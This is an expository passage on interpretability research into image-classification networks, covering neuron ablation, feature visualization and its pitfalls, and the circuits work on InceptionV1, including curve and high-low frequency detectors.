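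The rotation experiment is good evidence that neurons in this layer match human concepts better than random directions do. It doesn't show that they are the best directions, since the team tried only random rotations. A network also doesn't need this alignment to perform well. When the team trained an AlexNet with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, the number of detectors dropped significantly while accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 percent. More recent research often applies the same tests to neurons and directions. For example, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a "unit" broadly enough to include both.

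### Switching neurons off

None of these comparisons reveals whether the network uses a neuron. To find out, researchers switch it off, usually by fixing its activation at zero, and see how much worse the network performs. This is called ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to test whether selective neurons matter more than others. The team, at DeepMind, measured selectivity as

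(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the neuron's average activation for the category it responds to most and b is its average for all other categories. A neuron that averages 8 for goldfish and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. One that responds only to goldfish scores 1.

In a small network for handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from ablating it (0.095). In a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, ablating more selective neurons tended to do less damage (a correlation of −0.428), mainly because of the early layers. In an ImageNet network, ablating selective neurons did no more damage than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading.

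The warning is broader than the experiment supports. The formula ignores how strong a response is, so a neuron that averages 0.01 for goldfish and 0 for everything else also scores 1, and removing it may change very little. The experiment also measured selectivity only for the network's output categories, such as types of animal or vehicle. Wheels are not one of those categories, and the team said it had not tested whether its result applies to neurons that are selective for features like wheels.

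Overall accuracy can also hide the damage from removing a neuron. If a network with 365 categories loses 50 percentage points on one of them, its overall accuracy falls by only about 0.14 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured accuracy separately for each category in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. When they removed a bed neuron from a scene-trained AlexNet, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. In an ImageNet network, removing a wheel neuron most reduced accuracy for categories in which wheels are an important part.

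Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts a neuron's effect on overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the largest accuracy loss in any one category. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because the worst result across 365 categories would look bad even for a neuron that does nothing useful. But chance is unlikely to explain a 50-point loss, or the close match between what a neuron responds to and which categories lose accuracy.

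Bau and colleagues guarded against this problem in their 2020 study by choosing the neurons with one set of images and measuring the damage with another. They ranked the 512 neurons in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much each contributed to recognizing ski resorts. Network Dissection labeled the top four as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. The task was to tell ski resorts from all other scenes, and guessing would score 50 percent.

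| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy on all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other scene categories followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a category reduced accuracy to 53.0 percent on average. Neurons important to many categories tended to match a human concept more closely than those important to one or none.

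These results are strong evidence that the network relies on a few neurons for each kind of scene, and that many of those neurons respond to something recognizable. They don't prove that the snow neuron matters because it responds to snow. Ablation removes everything a neuron does, including any responses its label leaves out.

The same paper includes experiments on a network that generates pictures of churches, where the researchers could see directly what a group of neurons contributed. Switching off the 20 neurons that best matched trees removed 53.3 percent of the tree pixels, and the parts of buildings behind the trees appeared in their place. Switching on 20 door neurons added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky, so even here their effect depended on what the rest of the network was doing.

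## Pictures made to excite a neuron

The photographs that most activate a neuron can make it hard to tell what the neuron responds to, as with the one that turned out to respond to background grass. In feature visualization, a program instead creates an image from scratch and adjusts it until the neuron responds as strongly as possible.

### Climbing the gradient

The method starts by calculating, for each pixel, how much brightening it slightly would change the neuron's activation. Together, these numbers are called the gradient, which is what a saliency map displays. Feature visualization uses the gradient to change the image. The program brightens the pixels with positive numbers, darkens those with negative ones, and repeats the process on the new image.

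Take the edge neuron with weights 1, 0 and −1, and suppose brightness can range from 0 to 9. The program starts from an almost even gray, 5, 5, 4, which gives an activation of 1. The gradient is 1, 0, −1, so the first step produces 6, 5, 3 and an activation of 3. After four steps the image is 9, 5, 0, and the activation is 9, the highest possible.

The result correctly shows an edge with the bright side on the left. The middle pixel is still 5 only because it has no effect on the neuron, so the program never changed it. If the program had started from 2, 5, 9, the input with the blank saliency map, it would have changed nothing. In a real network, too, the result can depend on the starting point, because the program climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest.

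The full method looks for the image x that maximizes

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation, usually averaged over all positions in the image, R(x) is a penalty for looking unlike a natural image, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), call the search for an image with the highest activation "activation maximization."

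### Keeping the noise out

Without a penalty or other constraint, the program produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that the neuron still responds to strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compare the result to an optical illusion for neural networks. They trace part of the problem to the layers that shrink the grid, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they do not fully understand the rest. The fine patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer.

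Researchers have used three main kinds of constraint. The first penalizes high frequencies, meaning sharp changes from one pixel to the next. A common penalty, total variation, adds up the sizes of the differences between neighboring pixels. A row with brightness 9, 9, 9, 2, 2, 2 has a total of 7, while the same values arranged as 9, 2, 9, 2, 9, 2 have a total of 35. The penalty therefore favors the single edge over the stripes. But an even row scores 0, so the penalty also discourages real edges. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect.

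Another approach is to randomly shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step. A fine pattern that excites the neuron only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid stops doing so after a small shift, but a wheel still excites it. Most of the pictures in the 2017 article took 2,560 steps. At each step the program moved the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and moved it again by up to 8 pixels.

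The third kind of constraint, a learned prior, uses a second network, called a generator, that has learned to produce realistic images. The program adjusts the generator's input instead of the pixels. This gives the most lifelike results, but it can be hard to tell whether a detail is there because the neuron responds to it or because the generator tends to draw it. In general, a stronger constraint makes the result look more like a photograph, but also makes it more likely to include things that merely accompany what the neuron detects.

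Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also changed how the program adjusted the picture at each step. It changed the strength of wave patterns, ranging from broad to fine, instead of individual pixels, and the team rescaled these patterns so that fine noise built up more slowly. The pictures looked much better, though the team could not tell whether the program was reaching the same results faster or reaching different ones.

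### From the first images to the activation atlas

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced the basic method in 2009, with few constraints on the images. In 2013, Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman applied it to the category scores of an ImageNet network. In the same paper, they used the gradient to make saliency maps.

The method reached the public in 2015 through Google Research's *Inceptionism*, a blog post by Alexander Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka. They showed random noise gradually turning into bananas, and explained that this worked only if they required neighboring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. They were surprised that a network trained only to tell images apart contained so much of the information needed to make them.

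The team also applied the method to whole layers, which became known as DeepDream. The program usually starts from a photograph and changes it to increase the sum of the squared activations in a layer. Because of the squaring, a neuron with an activation of 10 has ten times as much influence on the next step as a neuron with an activation of 1 and the same gradient. Whatever the layer already responds to in the photograph therefore grows stronger, so a cloud that looks faintly like a dog can turn into one. Dogs appeared so often in these pictures that they became a familiar image of artificial intelligence.

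Jason Yosinski and colleagues released two open-source tools with *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). One showed the activations in every layer while a person moved around in front of a webcam. The other made images for individual neurons and combined several new constraints to make the images easier to recognize.

In 2017, *Feature Visualization* offered pictures for every neuron in InceptionV1. Because a single picture may show only one of the things a neuron responds to, the paper also described a way to make several images at once, with an extra term in the formula that rewarded differences between them. For neuron 143 in mixed4a, a single image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The varied images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs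 that activated it were consistent with this, including one of a spoon similar to fur in color and texture. For another neuron, 4e:55, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a March 2018 Google Research post announcing a Distill article of the same name, acknowledged that the earlier work had not shown how neurons affect what the network does. The article combined the pictures with estimates of how much each part of the network contributed to an answer. A reader could see, for example, that a detector for floppy ears raised the score for "Labrador retriever." Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), announcing the article on Google's open-source blog, also released Lucid, a software library for making the pictures. It came with notebooks that ran in a web browser, so anyone could repeat the work without installing anything.

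The activation atlas of 2019 showed combinations of neurons rather than single neurons. The program takes the activations that photographs produce in one layer and places similar sets near each other on a flat map. It then divides the map into a grid, averages the activations in each cell, and makes an image for each average. The pictures therefore represent combinations close to those that photographs produce, whereas a picture made for one neuron may put the network in a state that no photograph would.

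Researchers still use the basic method. In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Jensen (2026) applied it to DINOv3, a recent network that turns each image into a list of 384 numbers, to see what different directions in the space of those numbers represent.

### What a picture shows about its neuron

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that making images, unlike collecting photographs, separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. Part of this claim is easy to check. If an image of a ring on a blank background strongly activates a neuron, the neuron can respond without a car or a road in the image.

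The image doesn't show that the ring is necessary, because a completely different pattern might activate the neuron just as strongly. It also doesn't show which parts of the picture matter, since some may be left over from the starting noise, like the middle pixel in the earlier example, and others may have been added by a constraint. Images made this way usually activate neurons far more strongly than any photograph does, so they may be a poor guide to the weaker responses that make up most of a neuron's activity. They also don't show how the rest of the network uses the neuron, which researchers have to test separately, for instance by ablation.

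### Do the pictures help people predict a neuron?

If a picture explains a neuron, someone who has seen it should be able to predict what else the neuron responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on neurons from many layers of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Ten participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The example images were either feature visualizations or ordinary photographs.

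The made images helped a lot, but photographs helped more, and participants who saw photographs answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who were correct 91 percent of the time with photographs and 72 percent with made images. With only one example image instead of 18, the scores were 73 and 64 percent. People who knew about image networks did no better than those who didn't. Choosing neurons that seemed especially easy to interpret made no significant difference either, which is evidence against the suspicion that published pictures work only because researchers pick the best ones.

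Photographs had an advantage in this test because participants were matching them to other photographs. The researchers reasonably replied that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. A participant could also have chosen correctly for the wrong reason. If a neuron responds to grass and its top photographs all show dogs on lawns, someone who thinks it detects dogs will still often pick the right picture. Feature visualization is meant to prevent this mistake.

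Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and covered part of each with a square 90 pixels wide. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other it left the activation as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the neuron strongly. The 323 participants, recruited online, each saw only one kind of example image or none.

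| Example images | Choosing a photograph, Borowski and colleagues | Choosing a partly covered copy, Zimmermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Guessing would score 50 percent in both tests. In the second, participants did better with the made images than with no images, but not significantly better than with photographs. Mixing the two kinds, or blurring all but the most important part of each photograph, didn't help noticeably either. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only slightly higher than the online participants. Someone who knew nothing about the neuron and always chose the copy with the main object still visible would have scored about 63 percent.

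The test can't detect whether someone understands a neuron very precisely. The square covers about a sixth of a 224-by-224 image, so it may hide both a dog's eye and most of its face. Someone who knows that the neuron responds only to the eye has little advantage over someone who thinks it responds to the face. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pictures generally isolate what activates a neuron in a form people can use.

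Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel compared nine image networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They again asked people to predict which photographs would activate a neuron. Neither larger networks nor larger training datasets made the neurons easier to predict, and none of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1.

### Making the pictures lie

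A picture can also be entirely wrong about how a neuron responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by building a few extra neurons into InceptionV1. Suppose that F is the activation of a neuron for feathers and D that of a neuron for donuts. A small classifier, E, outputs 1 if the input is a photograph and 0 if it looks like a feature visualization in progress. The new neuron's activation can then be written as

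A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a visualization, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The neuron responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualization shows a donut.

The classifier was right 99.49 percent of the time, because visualizations begin as noise and never look much like photographs. The team used the trick on the whole last layer and could make the neurons' pictures show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In a different network, ResNet-50, they made all 512 neurons in a layer produce nearly identical pictures without changing accuracy. They did this without a classifier, by adding neurons that stay inactive for photographs and become active only at the extreme activations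 that feature visualization reaches.

A company could in principle use such a trick to hide something from an auditor, though the team considered this unlikely in practice. Their findings about networks that nobody has tampered with are more important. The team reasoned that if a visualization of "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons along the way as photographs of cats do. They found that ordinary networks process the visualizations largely along different paths.

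Some difference is expected because a photograph of a cat also contains a background, such as a sofa or a garden. However, Geirhos and colleagues used the similarity between photographs of different cats as their standard of comparison, and those photographs also differ in background. They also proved that feature visualization can guarantee a correct description of a neuron only if the researcher already knows a good deal about the network, because two neurons can respond most strongly to the same image and still behave differently on every photograph. They still considered the method useful and hoped that others would make it more reliable.

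### The dogs in the training images

Nick Cammarata worked with Olah on InceptionV1 at OpenAI and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the method had misled their group. The essay blames "weak interpretability tools" for making the network's late layers look more confused than they were. A Chinese-language article about the essay, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how dogs contributed to the problem.

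ImageNet has far more dogs than cars, and many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to parts of dogs, so a program that starts from noise is likely to move the image toward a dog. Once the image begins to look like one, each step adds more fur, eyes or snout, and the program can't undo those changes to look for a different image that excites the neuron. 高 describes this as falling into a "dog basin" and being unable to climb out.

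In this example, the visualizations of a group of neurons all showed dogs, and the team had called them dog neurons. Cammarata's group traced gradients and switched off connections, and concluded that the neurons respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, including the fronts of cars as well as dogs' faces. If that is right, the pictures showed things that did activate the neurons, but not what those things had in common with everything else that activated them.

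Cammarata's group now adjusts the constraints so that the program stays close to the activations that real photographs produce. This addresses the weakness that Geirhos's team found by comparing the paths of photographs and visualizations. The group also looks at what suppresses a neuron most, for a second clue to what it detects. Participants in the 2020 experiments had done better when they saw images from both extremes.

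The dog explanation fits the fur neuron from 2017, whose first picture looked like a dog's head, and it would help account for DeepDream's many dogs. But the abundance of dogs could also have affected the neurons. A network trained on thousands of pictures of dogs facing the camera may learn to respond more strongly to them than to cars facing the camera. A dog would then be the best single picture of what excites the neuron most. Retraining the network with fewer dogs would not separate the two explanations, because it would change both the neurons and the slopes the program climbs. A better check is to compare the original neurons' responses to photographs of dogs, cars and other objects, some facing the camera and some turned to the side.

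## Circuits: how a car detector is built from wheels and windows

Feature visualization can show what a neuron responds to, and ablation can show what goes wrong without it, but neither explains how the network produces the response. The explanation is in the weights, because a neuron's activation depends only on the activations in the previous layer and on the neuron's own weights and bias. In March 2020, *Zoom In*, an essay by a team at OpenAI, proposed to understand networks by reading these weights. It opened the Circuits thread, a series of nine articles in Distill, mostly about InceptionV1.

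Olah and colleagues made three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks, correspond to directions, and can be rigorously studied and understood. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form across different networks and tasks.

Olah's team called these claims speculative and modeled them on an early version of cell theory. In 1839, Theodor Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that each cell is both a separate entity and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. The first two claims survive in modern biology, but the third was badly wrong. The team thought it was worth stating a belief in a strong form even if it might also prove wrong.

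Researchers already disagreed about the first claim. Many took it for granted that some neurons are meaningful. Others suspected that networks rely mainly on texture, or on patterns too subtle for people to notice, and that people had misinterpreted the neurons that seemed to detect wheels or faces.

### Reading a circuit

A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them in the original network. In mathematical terms it is a subgraph. Each node is a neuron or a direction, and an edge joins two nodes in adjacent layers. If both nodes are neurons, the edge simply carries the network's weight from one to the other. If they are directions, its weight is

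w = Σ uᵢ Wᵢⱼ vⱼ

where uᵢ is the weight of neuron i in the earlier direction, vⱼ is the weight of neuron j in the later one, Wᵢⱼ is the network's weight from i to j, and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose that a wheel direction gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two neurons, whose weights to a car neuron are 4 and 2. The edge from the wheel direction to the car neuron then has a weight of 0.5×4 + 0.5×2 = 3.

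In an image network, each connection between two neurons usually has a small grid of weights instead of one number, because a wheel at the bottom of the later neuron's patch of the image may affect that neuron differently from a wheel at the top.

The essay's car detector, a neuron in mixed4c, shows why this matters. Wheel detectors in the layer before excite it at the bottom of its patch and inhibit it at the top. Window detectors do the reverse. The following made-up weights reduce the patch to two positions:

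| Input | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 3 | −2 |
| Wheels | −2 | 3 |

Let the bias be −4, and let each part have an activation of 1 where it appears. For an upright car, with windows above wheels, the sum is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, so the neuron is active. For an upside-down car, the sum is −2 − 2 − 4 = −8, which ReLU turns into 0. A bicycle has wheels at the bottom but no windows, so the sum is 3 − 4 = −1 and the activation is again 0. If all four weights were 3, the neuron would respond just as strongly to the upside-down car as to the upright one. The negative weights make the neuron sensitive to the arrangement of the parts as well as their presence.

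The weights can be used to predict, approximately, how the neuron will respond to untested pictures. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through a narrow intermediate step with its own ReLU. Olah's team multiplied the weights on either side of this step and ignored the ReLU. A circuit also leaves out a large number of small weights, whose combined effect may matter.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. This became one of the team's main reasons for proposing the superposition hypothesis.

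### Dogs facing left and right

A longer circuit, spanning four layers, detects dog heads. The network has one set of neurons for heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right. At each stage the two sets inhibit each other, and eventually both excite a neuron that responds to a dog's head facing either way. Olah's team called this pattern "unioning over cases" and found it in other parts of the network too.

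The researchers were surprised that training had produced separate pathways for animal heads facing in each direction, since an easier solution was available. A neuron could detect heads facing either way by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Instead, the neurons for a head with a neck respond when the head is on the correct side of the neck.

If the network really handles the two directions separately, damaging one pathway should mostly affect animals that face that way. The team tested this by removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network misclassified animals facing right. They knew to look for this effect only because they had studied the circuit. Ablation studies that measure accuracy by category would probably miss it, because "facing right" isn't an ImageNet category.

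### Seven arguments for curve detectors

The team put most of its effort into a simpler feature, curves. Nearly everyone agreed that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they detect heads or cars. Curves lie between the two and are easy to draw. In mixed3b, the team found ten neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and the team's later work added measurements, many of them for a single neuron, 3b:379.

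One argument is that feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the program rewarded variety. Another is that the ImageNet photographs with the strongest activations contained curves in the expected orientation. Many of these photographs for 3b:379 showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. The team traced its activation back to the neurons in mixed3a that had caused it, and found that those neurons were responding to the curved outlines.

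The team also drew its own curves so that it could vary one property at a time. Some of these simple drawings raised 3b:379 to 24 standard deviations above its average activation. Color and brightness made little difference, and angles activated the neuron more strongly as their corners became rounder. But barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron's response is much less stable than a person's judgment of the same drawing.

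To find out what weaker activations mean, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. His categories were curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves facing the wrong way. The images that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves. However, the neuron was active in only 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images that counted as curves seemed to produce a weak response or none.

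This is the same weakness that Gale and colleagues found in AlexNet's monarch butterfly neuron. Olah's team attributed it partly to labeling errors and the rarity of clear curves in photographs, so they did not calculate what share of curves the neuron misses. Instead, they measured how much each category contributed to the neuron's total activation, which gives strong responses more influence. If 90 images each produce an activation of 1 and a single image produces 100, that image accounts for 53 percent of the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of 3b:379's total activation.

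Almost half of the output therefore came from images without an obvious curve of the right kind. When the team traced the activations for these images, they found that many contained faint curves Cammarata had overlooked. This makes the label more plausible, but it also means the researchers used the network's activations to correct the human judgments they were testing the network against.

The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to different orientations, so when someone rotates a photograph of a curve, one neuron's activation fades as the next one's rises. The weights suggest how each neuron detects its curve. Its main inputs are simpler curve and line detectors in mixed3a. A five-by-five grid of weights connects a simple curve detector to a mixed3b neuron with the same orientation, and the positive weights in that grid trace a curve. At each point along it, a short piece of curve that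 runs in the right direction excites the neuron. Simple detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it at the same points. For a neuron that responds to a different orientation, the pattern of weights is rotated to match.

The neurons in the next layer that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and rounded three-dimensional shapes, as one would expect. The team saw no sign in the weights that anything unrelated to curves also activates the detectors, although it could not explain many of the smaller weights.

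The last and most demanding argument is that if the researchers understood the algorithm, they should be able to write it themselves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small artificial network without any training. They wrote a short Python program to set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, from edges up to curves. These neurons responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's did, across a range of radii and orientations. A vague or badly mistaken account of the weights would have been very unlikely to produce this match. But the match doesn't rule out that InceptionV1's neurons do something extra in photographs, where fur, leaves and shadows create many patterns that clean drawings lack.

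### The missing curve detectors

*Zoom In* stated that the curve detectors together cover all 360 degrees of orientation, but the team's later plots showed two large gaps and some smaller ones. The researchers explained these partly by "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations and help fill the gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, revisited the model's curve detectors using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as sums of learned directions. Some of these directions closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at several of the orientations for which no single neuron existed.

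Gorton also examined a double curve neuron, 3b:359. The method split it mainly into three features. Two each detected a single curve, and the third still detected both. When Gorton strengthened the penalty that makes the autoencoder use few features at a time, the double feature became weaker and the two single ones became stronger. This suggests the double feature came from a flaw in the method, but it's hard to be certain because changing the penalty also changes which explanations the method favors. Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and gives examples but no systematic count.

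These results support the original claim that InceptionV1 represents curves in a family of orientations. They also mean that the team missed part of the family because it looked at neurons one at a time, even though this was the most carefully studied group of neurons in the network.

### A feature nobody had predicted

Curve detectors are open to the objection that researchers found what they expected to find. Biologists had already discovered cells that respond to curves, and it's easy to guess that a vision system would need them. High-low frequency detectors are less open to this objection. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes 15 neurons in mixed3a that respond when one side of their patch of the image contains fine detail and the other side is smooth.

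In a row of eight pixels with brightness 9, 1, 9, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, both halves add up to 20, so a neuron that compares the brightness of the two sides outputs 0. But the left half changes sharply from pixel to pixel while the right half stays constant, and a high-low frequency detector responds to this difference. In photographs, the difference often occurs where an object in focus, such as the metal mesh of a microphone, stands in front of a blurred background.

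The team used the weights to find out how the network builds these detectors. The network might combine earlier neurons that already compare two sides of a patch, or it might place neurons for fine detail on one side and neurons for smooth areas on the other. To find out which, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple patterns. Here, each pattern consisted of a group of earlier neurons and a map of where that group excites or inhibits the detector.

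The same two groups accounted for most of the strong weights for all the detectors. Test images confirmed that one group responds to fine detail and the other to smooth areas, largely regardless of orientation. Where one group excites a detector, the other inhibits it. Detectors for different orientations use different arrangements of these two groups. InceptionV1's narrow intermediate step could have made the division look unusually neat, but the researchers found similar groups in networks without that step.

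The network seems to use the detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to them, eight help detect boundaries. Many of these later neurons ignore which side is sharp and which is smooth, as a boundary detector should.

### Similar neurons in mice

Some neuroscientists told Olah's team that animals might also have high-low frequency detectors. *Zoom In* suggested that if researchers discovered a new feature in an artificial network and later found it in a brain, this would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

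Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the first area of the cortex that handles vision. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to generate 20 images for each neuron that were as different from one another as possible, but that it predicted would each produce at least 85 percent of the response to the neuron's single best image. When they showed these images to the mice, the average response across 500 neurons was 75 percent of the response to the best image, so the predictions were fairly accurate.

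Many neurons had receptive fields with two parts, one that responded to a fixed pattern and one that responded to almost any piece cut from a particular texture. In about 77 percent of neurons, the texture part was tuned to finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors, and that both may help find object boundaries.

The resemblance is incomplete. InceptionV1's detectors respond to fine detail in general, whereas the mouse neurons were more selective. When the researchers replaced a neuron's preferred texture with one that suited a different neuron, its response fell to 74 percent. When they replaced the fixed pattern with random image patches, the response fell to 55 percent. The clearest evidence about boundaries came from the model of the mouse brain, not from the mice. In the model, 99.1 percent of neurons preferred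 images with a boundary, but only 39.2 percent preferred a boundary defined solely by a difference in fineness.

The study also wasn't an independent confirmation of a clean prediction. Ding's team was looking for any kind of image change that a neuron tolerates, and one of its members, Sophia Sanborn, had discussed links between neuroscience and circuits with Olah's team by 2020. Still, the study supports universality better than a similar finding in another image network would, because mice don't learn to see by training on ImageNet's labeled photographs.

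### Do other networks build the same circuits?

Image networks trained on photographs nearly always have edge and color-contrast detectors in their first layers. The universality hypothesis extends this observation to later layers and to the connections between them. Earlier studies had found neurons in different networks whose activations rose and fell together, but Olah's team didn't consider this enough to show that the neurons detected the same feature, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector would also be active in many of the same photographs. A better test would identify the same features in several layers of each network, then check whether similar weights connect them.

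In 2020, the team described its evidence as anecdotal. It had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four convolutional networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). It had also seen a few simple features recur in networks trained to recognize scenes.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* came closer to meeting the stricter test. The team found the detectors in four networks, between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the layers. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, it also found that the detectors combine the same two components as in InceptionV1.

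Vision transformers are a harder case, because they cut an image into patches and process them with attention heads and layers of neurons, much as a language model processes tokens. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from three such networks and labeled 6,600 of the features by hand. The second layer of one network contained curve features that each responded to a particular angle and together covered the full circle. A more complex curve feature was also built up in a familiar way, with color contrasts combining into lines, lines into a simple curve, and lines and curves into the complex one.

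The same network has a loose counterpart to the car detector, a feature for freight cars that drew on features for wheels, containers and graffiti. Graffiti is common on freight cars but doesn't make something a freight car. For seven categories with misleading cues like this, the team switched off the feature responsible. The network became better at telling the real object from images that contained only the cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while its accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, falling from 84.9 to 84.8 percent.

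"Circuit" has a looser meaning in this work than in *Zoom In*. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each feature influences the next, without reading the weights of the attention heads and neurons in between. Because they averaged each feature over all positions in the image, their method can show that wheels contribute to detecting a freight car, but not whether the wheels have to be at the bottom. There is therefore good evidence that very different networks learn curves and build them from lines, but much weaker evidence that they recognize whole objects by the same steps.

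Olah's team thought circuits research would survive if universality were false, but its purpose would change. If universality held broadly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it for each new network. Otherwise, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and start again whenever a company replaced one.

### Hand-picked examples

The team's work on curves could be entirely correct without showing that networks in general consist of understandable parts. The researchers chose which circuits to publish, and they would naturally choose ones that made sense. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who had led the DeepMind study of ablation, made a broader version of this criticism in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020). They argued that the field relied too heavily on intuitions drawn from individual examples, and they used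 research on single neurons as one of their two main cases. They thought researchers should treat such intuitions as a starting point for specific hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong.

Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn described as a science without a paradigm, in which researchers don't yet agree on what to study or how to judge the results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks that score interpretability methods, and others wanted experiments on whether explanations help users. Olah's team instead proposed the standards of natural science. Researchers would make factual claims about a particular network, as a biologist does about an organism, and others would try to refute them. Small circuits suited this approach because claims about them are easy to test.

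They also defended qualitative work by comparing it to early microscopy. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells in the 1660s changed biology even though they contained no statistics. The comparison shows that a descriptive result can be important, but not how to tell whether a particular description is right.

The team's answer to the falsifiability objection is convincing for individual circuits. The handmade curve detectors could have failed to match the real ones, and removing the head-and-neck detector could have had no effect on animals facing right. The general claim that features are typically understandable is much harder to refute, because no single unexplained neuron counts against it. *Zoom In* says that many neurons seem mysterious at first but usually turn out to have a simple explanation, so an unexplained neuron may just need more work. If nobody ever explains it, the real feature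 may be some other direction in the layer.

Random samples would be a better test of the general claim, because researchers would then have to report the neurons they couldn't explain. Olah's team took a small step toward this by publishing an interactive catalogue of InceptionV1's first five layers. Readers could click on any neuron and see the 50 neurons in the previous layer most strongly connected to it, including those that didn't fit a simple explanation.

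### How much of InceptionV1 the team explained

The catalogue covers 1,056 neurons, about a tenth of the network. The team sorted them into families such as line detectors, color contrasts and boundaries, but warned that it had made up some families for convenience and had studied many neurons for only a few minutes each. Some neurons in mixed3b fit no family. Olah's estimate that his team understood about 3,000 neurons "quite well" must therefore include many that it had examined far less closely than the curve detectors.

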